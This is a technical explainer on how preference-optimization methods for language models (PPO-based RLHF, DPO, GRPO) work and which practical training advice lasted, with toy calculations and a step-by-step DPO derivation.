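# From PPO to DPO to GRPO: How Preference-Optimization Algorithms Succeeded One Another, and What Practical Knowledge Lasted

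## What does preference optimization try to do?

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about which of its possible answers are better. It comes late in a model's development. Developers first pretrain a network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. After the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which Lambert and others made by training the same base model further, answered in two sentences and stopped.

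That further training is called post-training. Its simplest step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token. The training after SFT used to be a small finishing step. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%. The standard algorithm for the stage after SFT has changed several times since 2022, and each time engineers have had to find out which of their tricks still worked.

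### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt x, it assigns every possible answer y a probability π(y|x), the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is simpler than a game or a robot's task because the answer does not determine the next prompt and the reward usually arrives once, for the whole answer.

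A toy case makes the later algorithms easier to compare. One prompt, say an arithmetic problem, has only four possible answers. A and D reach the right result by different routes, and B and C are wrong. The reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage, gives them these probabilities:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 |
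| C | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 |

The expected reward is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. Training should raise that number by moving probability from B and C to A and D.

### From comparisons to a score

Here the rewards are given. Nobody can write a formula for the reward a poem or a piece of advice should get, though most people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) handled tasks like these, where the environment supplies no reward, by having a person watch two short clips of behavior and choose the better one.

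Preference optimization learns from comparisons, although marks out of ten would carry more information. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked people for absolute scores, but found that they could not give fine-grained ones consistently. In the paper's tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons also avoid a limit of SFT, which needs someone who can write a good answer. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, judging an answer is far easier than writing one.

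A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a reward r and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the toy case, A beats B with probability σ(1), about 0.73, and beats D with probability 0.5. These probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. The derivation of DPO later relied on this property.

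Training a reward model means running the formula backwards, from observed choices to scores. Developers usually take the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, with winner y_w and loser y_l, they minimize

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher and rises to 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so pairs scored in the wrong order produce the largest corrections.

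In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because the same answer appeared in different pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting and took less compute, since the model had to process each answer only once.

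A reward model's score is respectably accurate but still a noisy target for optimization. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for other labelers. Lambert objects more fundamentally that helpfulness, honesty, tone and length are all combined into one number. The classical theorem that justifies using a single utility number, by von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), assumes among other things that preferences are transitive. Human preferences about complex answers sometimes are not, and they also shift with time and framing. The objection seems right, but a reward model can be useful without measuring anyone's true utility, provided it correctly orders the answers that the policy actually produces. That condition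 is one reason the objective has a second half.

### Reward minus a price for moving

PPO-based RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO share one goal, and GRPO in its original form keeps it too:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and over the answers that the policy gives to them. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favors answers that the reference model rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. Three candidate policies for the toy prompt, with natural logarithms, show the trade:

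| Policy | Expected reward | KL | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reference | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| A 0.8, D 0.2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

At β = 0.1, the best of the three policies keeps both correct answers in their original proportion of four to one. The policy that always gives A earns the same reward but incurs a larger penalty. At β = 1, the penalty is so large that leaving the original policy unchanged is better than either change, though a smaller shift toward A and D would be better still.

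Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety when the policy could otherwise collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues, whose labelers judged only the style of a text, also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

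How much the penalty is needed depends partly on where the reward comes from. A program that compares a final number with the known solution does not lose accuracy on unusual answers the way a reward model does. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

### The policy gradient

Nobody can maximize this objective by ordinary differentiation through the reward, because an answer is a string of discrete tokens and not a smooth function of the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods work by trial. They sample answers, score them, and then adjust the parameters so that answers with good scores become likelier and answers with bad scores less likely. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient is

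∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more probable. The factor in front sets how far to move along it and whether to move forward or backward. The baseline b estimates the expected reward for this prompt, and the advantage r − b is how much better the answer was than expected.

Subtracting b does not change the result on average. Probabilities must sum to one, so making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. The pushes toward all the answers, each weighted by how often the policy gives that answer, therefore cancel exactly, and multiplying them all by the same b leaves the sum at zero. The only condition, according to Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, is that b must not depend on the answer sampled.

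What changes is the noise. Suppose the toy policy has one adjustable score per answer, and exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives the probabilities. Consider the pushes on A's score, starting from the reference probabilities:

| Sampled answer | Push on A, no baseline | Push on A, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| B or C | 0 | +0.2 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.2 |

D lowers A's score because promoting one correct answer takes probability from the other. The average push is +0.2 in both columns, but the baseline cuts the variance from 0.12 to 0.02. Without it, an engineer would need six times as many sampled answers for an equally steady estimate. The baseline also lets wrong answers contribute to the update, whereas B and C contribute nothing in the middle column. Much of the difference between PPO and GRPO is in how they obtain b. PPO trains a second network to predict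 it, while GRPO averages the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

The E in the formula is an average over answers from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so answers sampled before the update come from a different policy than the current one. Training is on-policy when it uses answers that the current policy has just produced, and offline when it uses a fixed set collected beforehand. For example, a hundred answers sampled from the toy reference model include about ten copies of D. If training then raises D's probability to 0.5, a fresh batch of a hundred contains about fifty copies, while the fixed set still contains about ten. Offline training takes less compute because no model has to generate text during training, and DPO in its original form is offline.

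Fresh comparisons can help the reward model too. Ziegler and colleagues compared runs that kept collecting human comparisons of the changing policy's outputs with runs that used only comparisons of the original model's outputs. In both, the policy trained on its own new samples. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy whose reward model was kept up to date 71% of the time. For the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, they had no clear preference.

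### Two changes that travel together

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, which they trained with SFT, then a reward model, then PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which trains on preference pairs with a classification loss and needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. By Lambert's account, DPO dominated open models in 2024. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024. That November, *Tulu 3* named training against an automatic check "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), and in January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with such checks at large scale. In 2026, several developers began to train many specialist models and merge their skills into one model, still using reinforcement learning to train the specialists.

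The update rule (PPO, DPO, GRPO) and the source of the reward (human comparisons, a learned model, a verifier) are separate choices. GRPO and verifiable rewards became popular together, but neither requires the other. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model. *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards, giving 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and kept the InstructGPT objective but replaced the reward model with a verifier. DPO doesn't require human preferences either, since *DeepSeekMath* built DPO pairs for its comparison of methods by checking which answers were correct. The same paper treats whether the training answers are freshly generated or come from a fixed set as another separate choice.

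Separating the reward source from the algorithm makes practical advice easier to judge. If a laboratory moves from PPO with a reward model to GRPO with a verifier and gets a better model, nobody can tell from that result alone which change helped. Advice also goes out of date at different rates depending on whether it concerns the reward source, such as rules for collecting comparisons, or the algorithm, such as rules for limiting the size of an update.

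This report gives each piece of practical advice one of four verdicts, based on what happened to it as the standard method changed. Advice is *obsolete* if current recipes no longer contain the part it concerned, or if later experiments showed it to be wrong. It was *set aside and later revived* if one generation of methods dropped it and a later one took it up again. It *carried over in changed form* if it still serves the same purpose by different means. For example, PPO-based RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Advice is *unchanged* if an engineer who learned it on InstructGPT could apply it today without modification. The verdicts apply to individual pieces of advice rather than whole algorithms. For example, GRPO subtracts a baseline as PPO does, so that practice is unchanged, but advice on training the network that predicts PPO's baseline had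 no use in GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* presented it.

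## How did PPO-based RLHF work, and what did running it require?

PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets its baseline from a second trained network, the critic, and limits the size of each update with a rule called clipping. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the method and illustrated it on a continuous control problem, the kind of task simulated robots perform. PPO reached language models in 2019. Lambert recounts that many early RLHF projects built on it because people knew ChatGPT's developers had used a variant.

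### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT). The policy generates an answer to each, and the training program records the probability the policy assigned to every token it chose. The reward model then assigns a single score to each finished answer, given its prompt.

Before using the score, the program penalizes the policy for drifting from the frozen reference model. It runs the reference model over the same answer and gives each token a reward of −β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that token. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model gets a reward of −0.014, and one that is half as likely gets +0.014. Over many sampled answers, the negative rewards outweigh the positive ones because the average penalty is proportional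 to the KL divergence, which cannot be negative.

The reward model's score goes to the last token only, and every other token has a reward close to zero, so the program uses a critic to estimate which tokens contributed to the result. At each position in an answer, the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. If its prediction rises after a token, that token probably helped. The program turns the predictions into an advantage for each token and uses the advantages to update the policy. It also updates the critic to bring its predictions closer to the actual rewards. Then it discards the answers and samples new ones.

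PPO-based RLHF requires four language models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give the need to coordinate them as one reason PPO was hard to scale up. The policy and the critic are trained, so each also needs memory for gradients and optimizer state, which take up more space than the model itself. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used machines with eight H100 GPUs, but even with a policy of only 6.9 billion parameters, they had to move the reference and reward models from GPU memory to the host computer's memory.

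Ouyang and colleagues saved memory by using a reward model and a critic, each with 6 billion parameters, for policies of every size. With the 175-billion-parameter policy and its reference model, the total was 362 billion parameters, compared with 700 billion for four full-size models. In their preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models were more stable to train and led to equally strong policies.

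### How the critic assigns credit

Suppose the policy writes a three-token answer. The critic predicts a final reward of 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.9 before the third, and the answer then earns a reward of 1. Leave out the KL penalty, and count later rewards in full, without discounting, as RLHF normally does. One way to judge a token is by how much it changed the critic's forecast:

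δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

Here r_t is the reward that arrives with token t, V_t is the forecast before the token, and the forecast after the last token is zero. The three tokens get credit of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. These numbers contain little noise, but their accuracy depends on the critic. If the right forecast before the third token was 0.7 instead of 0.9, the second token did not improve the expected reward, yet it still gets credit for 0.2.

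Another way to compute the advantages is to ignore the later forecasts and subtract V_t from the actual reward, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. An error in the third forecast then no longer affects the second token's advantage, but the advantages are noisier because each one depends on everything the policy happened to generate after that token.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two with a setting λ between 0 and 1:

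A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.295 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The middle row is easiest to calculate backwards. The third token's advantage is 0.1, the second's is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.295, and the first's is 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.295, or about 0.48.

The effect of λ is clearer in answers longer than three tokens. Huang and colleagues used 0.95 for summaries of up to 53 tokens, where a surprise at the last token reaches the first with a weight of 0.95⁵², or about 0.07. In an answer of several hundred tokens, that weight is practically zero, so the final reward affects the training of the opening tokens only through the critic's forecasts. Zheng and colleagues compared settings and found, as expected, that a λ of 0 gave less variance but made training numerically less stable,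 while a λ of 1 gave more variance. They settled on 0.9.

The critic learns by regression. Its loss is the squared difference between each forecast and the reward that followed, so in the example the forecast of 0.5 receives the largest correction and the forecast of 0.9 the smallest. The correction to 0.5 may be wrong, because an opening that leads to success half the time is worth 0.5. Other answers with similar openings will fail and pull the forecast back down. The critic therefore needs many answers before its forecasts are reliable, and the policy is already training on those forecasts in the meantime.

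### What clipping does

Generating answers is slow, so engineers usually take more than one gradient step on each batch. Ouyang and colleagues split their 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and took one step on each group. Huang and colleagues took four steps on the whole batch. From the second step on, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy, and PPO corrects for that with the importance ratio ρ. This is each token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the policy does.

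Multiplying the advantage by this ratio is a legitimate correction, but it gives the optimizer a reason to keep pushing. A token with a positive advantage adds more to the objective the likelier it becomes, and a single batch could carry the policy a long way on the strength of a few noisy estimates. PPO's objective removes that incentive:

J = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the bounds with the nearest bound. With the usual ε of 0.2, the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2, and the objective has these effects on a sampled token:

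| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises its probability | Raises its probability | No push |
| Negative advantage | No push | Lowers its probability | Lowers its probability |

A token contributes no gradient once the policy has moved its probability far enough in the desired direction. With an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, the objective is the smaller of 1.5 and the clipped value, 1.2. Raising the ratio further leaves the objective at 1.2, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1 at the same ratio, earlier steps have made a bad token more likely. The objective is then the smaller of −1.5 and −1.2, which falls as the ratio grows, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability down. Without the minimum, clipping would remove this correction too.

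Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but clipping compares it with the version that generated the current batch, while the penalty compares it with the model from before training. A policy can therefore stay within the clipping bounds in every batch and still end up far from where it began. If each batch raised a token's probability by the permitted 20%, that probability would grow 38-fold in twenty batches, and InstructGPT's training ran for 500.

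PPO is best known for clipping, but clipping may not be what kept RLHF stable. When Zheng and colleagues varied the clipping bounds, the results hardly changed, and clipping did not stabilize training the way the KL penalty did. This is probably because they took few steps per batch at a very low learning rate, which would have kept most ratios near 1 even without clipping. Clipping should matter more when engineers reuse each batch heavily or train the policy on answers from an older version of it.

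### InstructGPT

The recipe took about five years to reach chat models. In 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They used 5,000 human comparisons to train it to continue text in a requested style, and labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Their summarization models, however, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and others returned to summarization in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), and InstructGPT closely followed their procedure.

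Ouyang and colleagues applied PPO-based RLHF to whatever tasks customers gave GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, and the reward model stage used about 33,000 prompts with rankings. PPO then ran on about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels, and the policy generated 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt.

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks that had to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The prompts came mainly from users of early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar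 on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

The famous comparison with GPT-3 measured the effect of InstructGPT's whole pipeline, including the demonstrations, rather than PPO alone, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. Labelers also ranked the PPO models above models with supervised fine-tuning alone, which shows that the later stages helped. But the study did not compare PPO with a rival algorithm, so it leaves open whether a simpler way of using the same rankings would have done as well.

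The method also took far less computation than pretraining, though getting it to work was difficult. PPO for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### What the equations left out

Engineers outside OpenAI could not reproduce its results from the published formulas alone. Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization project with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and documented more than twenty implementation details, many of which they had to recover from OpenAI's code. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred their best model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Part of that margin came from the judge favoring longer summaries, but the PPO models beat the supervised ones at every length.

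Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, tested the tricks one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, then combined the best into a recipe they named PPO-max. Huang and colleagues had mostly copied what OpenAI did and tested removing only a few items, so their list shows what a working system contained but not which parts it needed. Zheng and colleagues did test individual parts, but they cut many runs short and looked mainly at stability, which does not guarantee better answers.

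### Starting the critic

A critic with a random output layer produces random advantages, so the policy's first updates follow noise. The usual remedy was to start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this, as did Huang and colleagues, who argue that it improves the early gradients and reduces drift.

The copy is not a very good critic, though, because reward model training uses only the score at the end of an answer and does nothing to make earlier outputs meaningful. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end. If a critic starts with predictions that low, almost any finished answer will at first score far above what it predicted.

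When Zheng and colleagues tried the alternative, starting the critic from the SFT model with a random output layer, training converged to similar results. It helped more to train the critic alone until its predictions were accurate, and only then start updating the policy. They recommended this instead of the usual learning-rate warmup. Their test is the better evidence here, and it suggests that the critic's accuracy when the policy starts to learn matters more than its initial weights. All of this advice could remain useful only in methods that kept a critic.

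### Putting rewards on a known scale

Comparisons don't set a zero point for rewards, so two equally accurate reward models can score the same answer 3 and 300. Other parts of the system depend on these scores. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same β penalizes drift only half as much relative to the reward the policy can gain. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the rewards of the original model's answers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ouyang and colleagues only shifted the rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

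Many implementations also rescaled values within each batch during training by "whitening" them, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. PPO code commonly whitens the advantages so that a batch with unusually large ones doesn't cause an unusually large update. Whitening the rewards as well (without removing their mean) was optional. When Huang and colleagues tested this, the policy wrote shorter summaries, which did worse with the judge. Among summaries of the same length, whitening the rewards made no difference.

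Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their standard deviation did not prevent collapse, but normalizing and clipping them stabilized training, at least for a time. Normalizing and clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune, and some combinations of these measures interfered with one another. They recommended normalizing and clipping only the rewards.

Fixing the zero point corrected a problem with learned reward models, so it is unnecessary with a verifier that always gives 1 or 0. Normalizing the advantages, however, requires only that a method have advantages, as every policy-gradient method does, and GRPO later included a version of it in its definition.

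### Setting the price of drift

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they fixed the distance and let β vary. After each batch, a controller compared the measured KL divergence with a target and adjusted the price:

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1e)

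The error e is the gap between the measured KL and the target, divided by the target and limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 and the measured KL is 15, e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates.

A controller this slow can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive β gained reward and then lost it midway through training, because the policy had already drifted so far that the growing penalty outweighed everything else. PPO without any KL control reached a higher reward but drifted much further. Runs with an adaptive β also still needed supervision. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers used an adaptive β but discarded every run that finished with a KL above 20, because in their experience such policies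 wrote repetitive text that exploited the reward.

InstructGPT used a constant β, as did Huang and colleagues, who set it to 0.05. A constant β did not guarantee good results either. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with the 1-billion-parameter model reached KL values of about 50 and 85. Both scored well on the training objective even after the KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. This problem, called reward overoptimization, also occurred with methods other than PPO.

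Researchers disagreed about whether the penalty mattered. Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic had used a β of 0.001 and seen little effect, whereas they found the penalty critical for long runs. The two settings are hard to compare without knowing how widely each team's rewards were spread. Zheng and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied, but advised against it because changing one threshold by just 10% made training fail.

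The KL penalty works without the critic or clipping, so it could remain in use after PPO wherever people kept training against learned rewards. People had less reason to keep the controller that adjusted β, since a fixed β often worked as well.

### Answers that never end

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Training cuts answers off at a maximum length, so some never reach that token. The reward model learns to give its score at the end token, so its output for a truncated answer is meaningless, and a policy could get a high reward for text that runs on.

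Huang and colleagues describe a fix that gives every unfinished answer a score of −1 instead of running the reward model on it. This makes the reward well defined and teaches the policy to finish within the limit. They also warn against the common shortcut of using the end token as filler for short training examples. The training code ignores filler, so the model never learns to produce the end token and keeps writing.

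A score of −1 works as a penalty only if ordinary answers score higher. Huang and colleagues print two SFT-model summaries that their largest reward model scored −3.4 and −4.0. A summary that never ended would have scored higher than both, at −1. An engineer who copied the −1 without the reward scale that went with it could end up rewarding summaries that never end.

This constant is specific to learned reward models whose score is taken at the end token. But any method that samples answers up to a length limit needs a rule for scoring unfinished answers, whatever the source of the reward.

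### Keeping old skills

PPO made GPT-3 better at following instructions and worse at some things it could already do. Ouyang and colleagues named this loss an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the PPO stage: for each small batch, they added the gradient for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data to the gradient from PPO. They used eight times as many pretraining examples as PPO answers. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt:

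| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mixture recovered most of the loss, and labelers liked the resulting answers about as well. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler solution, a larger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at a β of 2, a hundred times their usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably stayed low because the penalty applies only to the answers that the policy writes to its training prompts, so it does little to protect translation if those prompts rarely ask for it.

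Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in Chinese. PPO lowered their model's score on C-Eval, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and mixing in pretraining data recovered part of the drop. The mixing uses an extra loss term that doesn't depend on critics, clipping or rewards, so an engineer could add it to any later algorithm that causes the same forgetting.

### Checking that training is working

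One small detail in Huang and colleagues' list is that they turned off dropout, a common training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token slightly different probabilities each time, so the importance ratio differs from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable too. Any algorithm that uses importance ratios, with or without a critic, needs the two probabilities in each ratio to come from matching computations.

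The advice least tied to PPO is about what to monitor during training. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with a plain version of PPO, the training loss stabilized and the reward kept climbing, but people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the answers. The problem was visible in three other measurements. KL divergence from the reference model rose, answers grew longer, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token, fell as the policy settled into a few fixed patterns. Tracking these doesn't require a critic, and only KL divergence requires a reference model.

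## How does DPO train on preferences without reinforcement learning?

PPO works toward the best policy by trial, one batch of sampled answers at a time. DPO (direct preference optimization) relies on an exact solution to the objective, reward minus a KL penalty. Nobody can compute that solution for a real language model, but Rafailov and colleagues showed how to turn it into a loss on preference pairs. Engineers can minimize this loss much as in supervised fine-tuning.

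### The best policy has a formula

In *Lecture 6*, Lambert divides the derivation into four steps: find the formula for the best policy under a given reward, solve it for the reward, insert the result into the Bradley-Terry model, and obtain the loss.

For one prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize. Because r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), both terms fit into a single logarithm:

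minimize E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))]

This is almost the KL divergence between the policy and the expression under the division sign, which is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward. The only obstacle is that these products don't add up to 1. Call their sum over all possible answers Z(x). Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution, and it changes the quantity to minimize only by log Z(x), which is the same for every policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

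π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In the four-answer example with β = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e, about 2.72, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The products are 1.087, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.272. They add up to Z = 1.859, and dividing each by Z gives probabilities of 0.585, 0.161, 0.108 and 0.146. This policy scores 0.62 on the objective, compared with 0.50 for the reference model. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the best policy gives A almost exactly 80% of the time and D 20%.

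Z is quick to compute when there are only four possible answers. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of exactly 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over answers of every length. The formula was known before DPO, but this sum made it hard to use.

### The sum cancels

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

An answer's reward is therefore β times the log of how much likelier the best policy has made it, plus a constant for the prompt. In the example, log Z is 0.62:

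| Answer | Reference | Best policy | Log ratio | Log ratio + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.585 | 0.38 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.161 | −0.62 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.108 | −0.62 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.38 | 1 |

The last column recovers the original rewards. To compare A with B, though, nobody needs log Z. The difference between their log ratios is 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, which is already the difference between their rewards. The Bradley-Terry model uses only such differences, so when the formula for the reward goes into it, the constant cancels:

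P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

The same reasoning works for policies that are not yet the best one. Any policy is optimal for some reward, namely β times its own log ratio, and this is called its implicit reward. Training can therefore adjust the policy until its implicit rewards explain the choices that people made. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the DPO loss is

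loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the score. So DPO does train a reward model, but that model and the policy are the same network. The loss for each pair depends on four numbers: the log probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. Once these are computed, the loss takes about four lines of code.

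### What each update does

The gradient of the loss is

−β · w · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))

A training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The weight w measures how wrong the policy's current ranking is. To compute it, subtract the preferred answer's implicit reward from the rejected answer's and apply σ to the difference. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and w is 0.5. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is higher by two, and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by two.

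The weight also determines when training stops. If many people compare A with B in the toy case, A wins 73% of the time. Once A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's, each vote for A has a weight of 0.27 and each vote for B has a weight of 0.73. The total push in each direction is then 0.73 × 0.27, so the two cancel. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate into meaningless text.

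Most datasets contain only one vote per pair, so there are no opposing votes to limit the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. The loss also depends only on this gap, so the preferred answer's probability can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. Several later variants tried to fix this problem.

The coefficient β has the same meaning as in PPO but works differently. PPO penalizes drift from the reference model during training, whereas DPO never measures that drift. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that DPO's constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires the policy to change the odds between two answers by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model. If the whole change falls on one 200-token answer, each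 token's probability changes by about 5% on average.

### Where the derivation can fail

DPO and PPO-based RLHF have the same target policy only if three conditions hold. The first is that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The closest fit gives all three answers the same score, so DPO would leave them in their original proportions. Disagreement between annotators causes a similar problem. If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, the comparisons average out to indifference, and Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the two groups. A conventional reward model relies on the same assumption, so switching to PPO wouldn't help.

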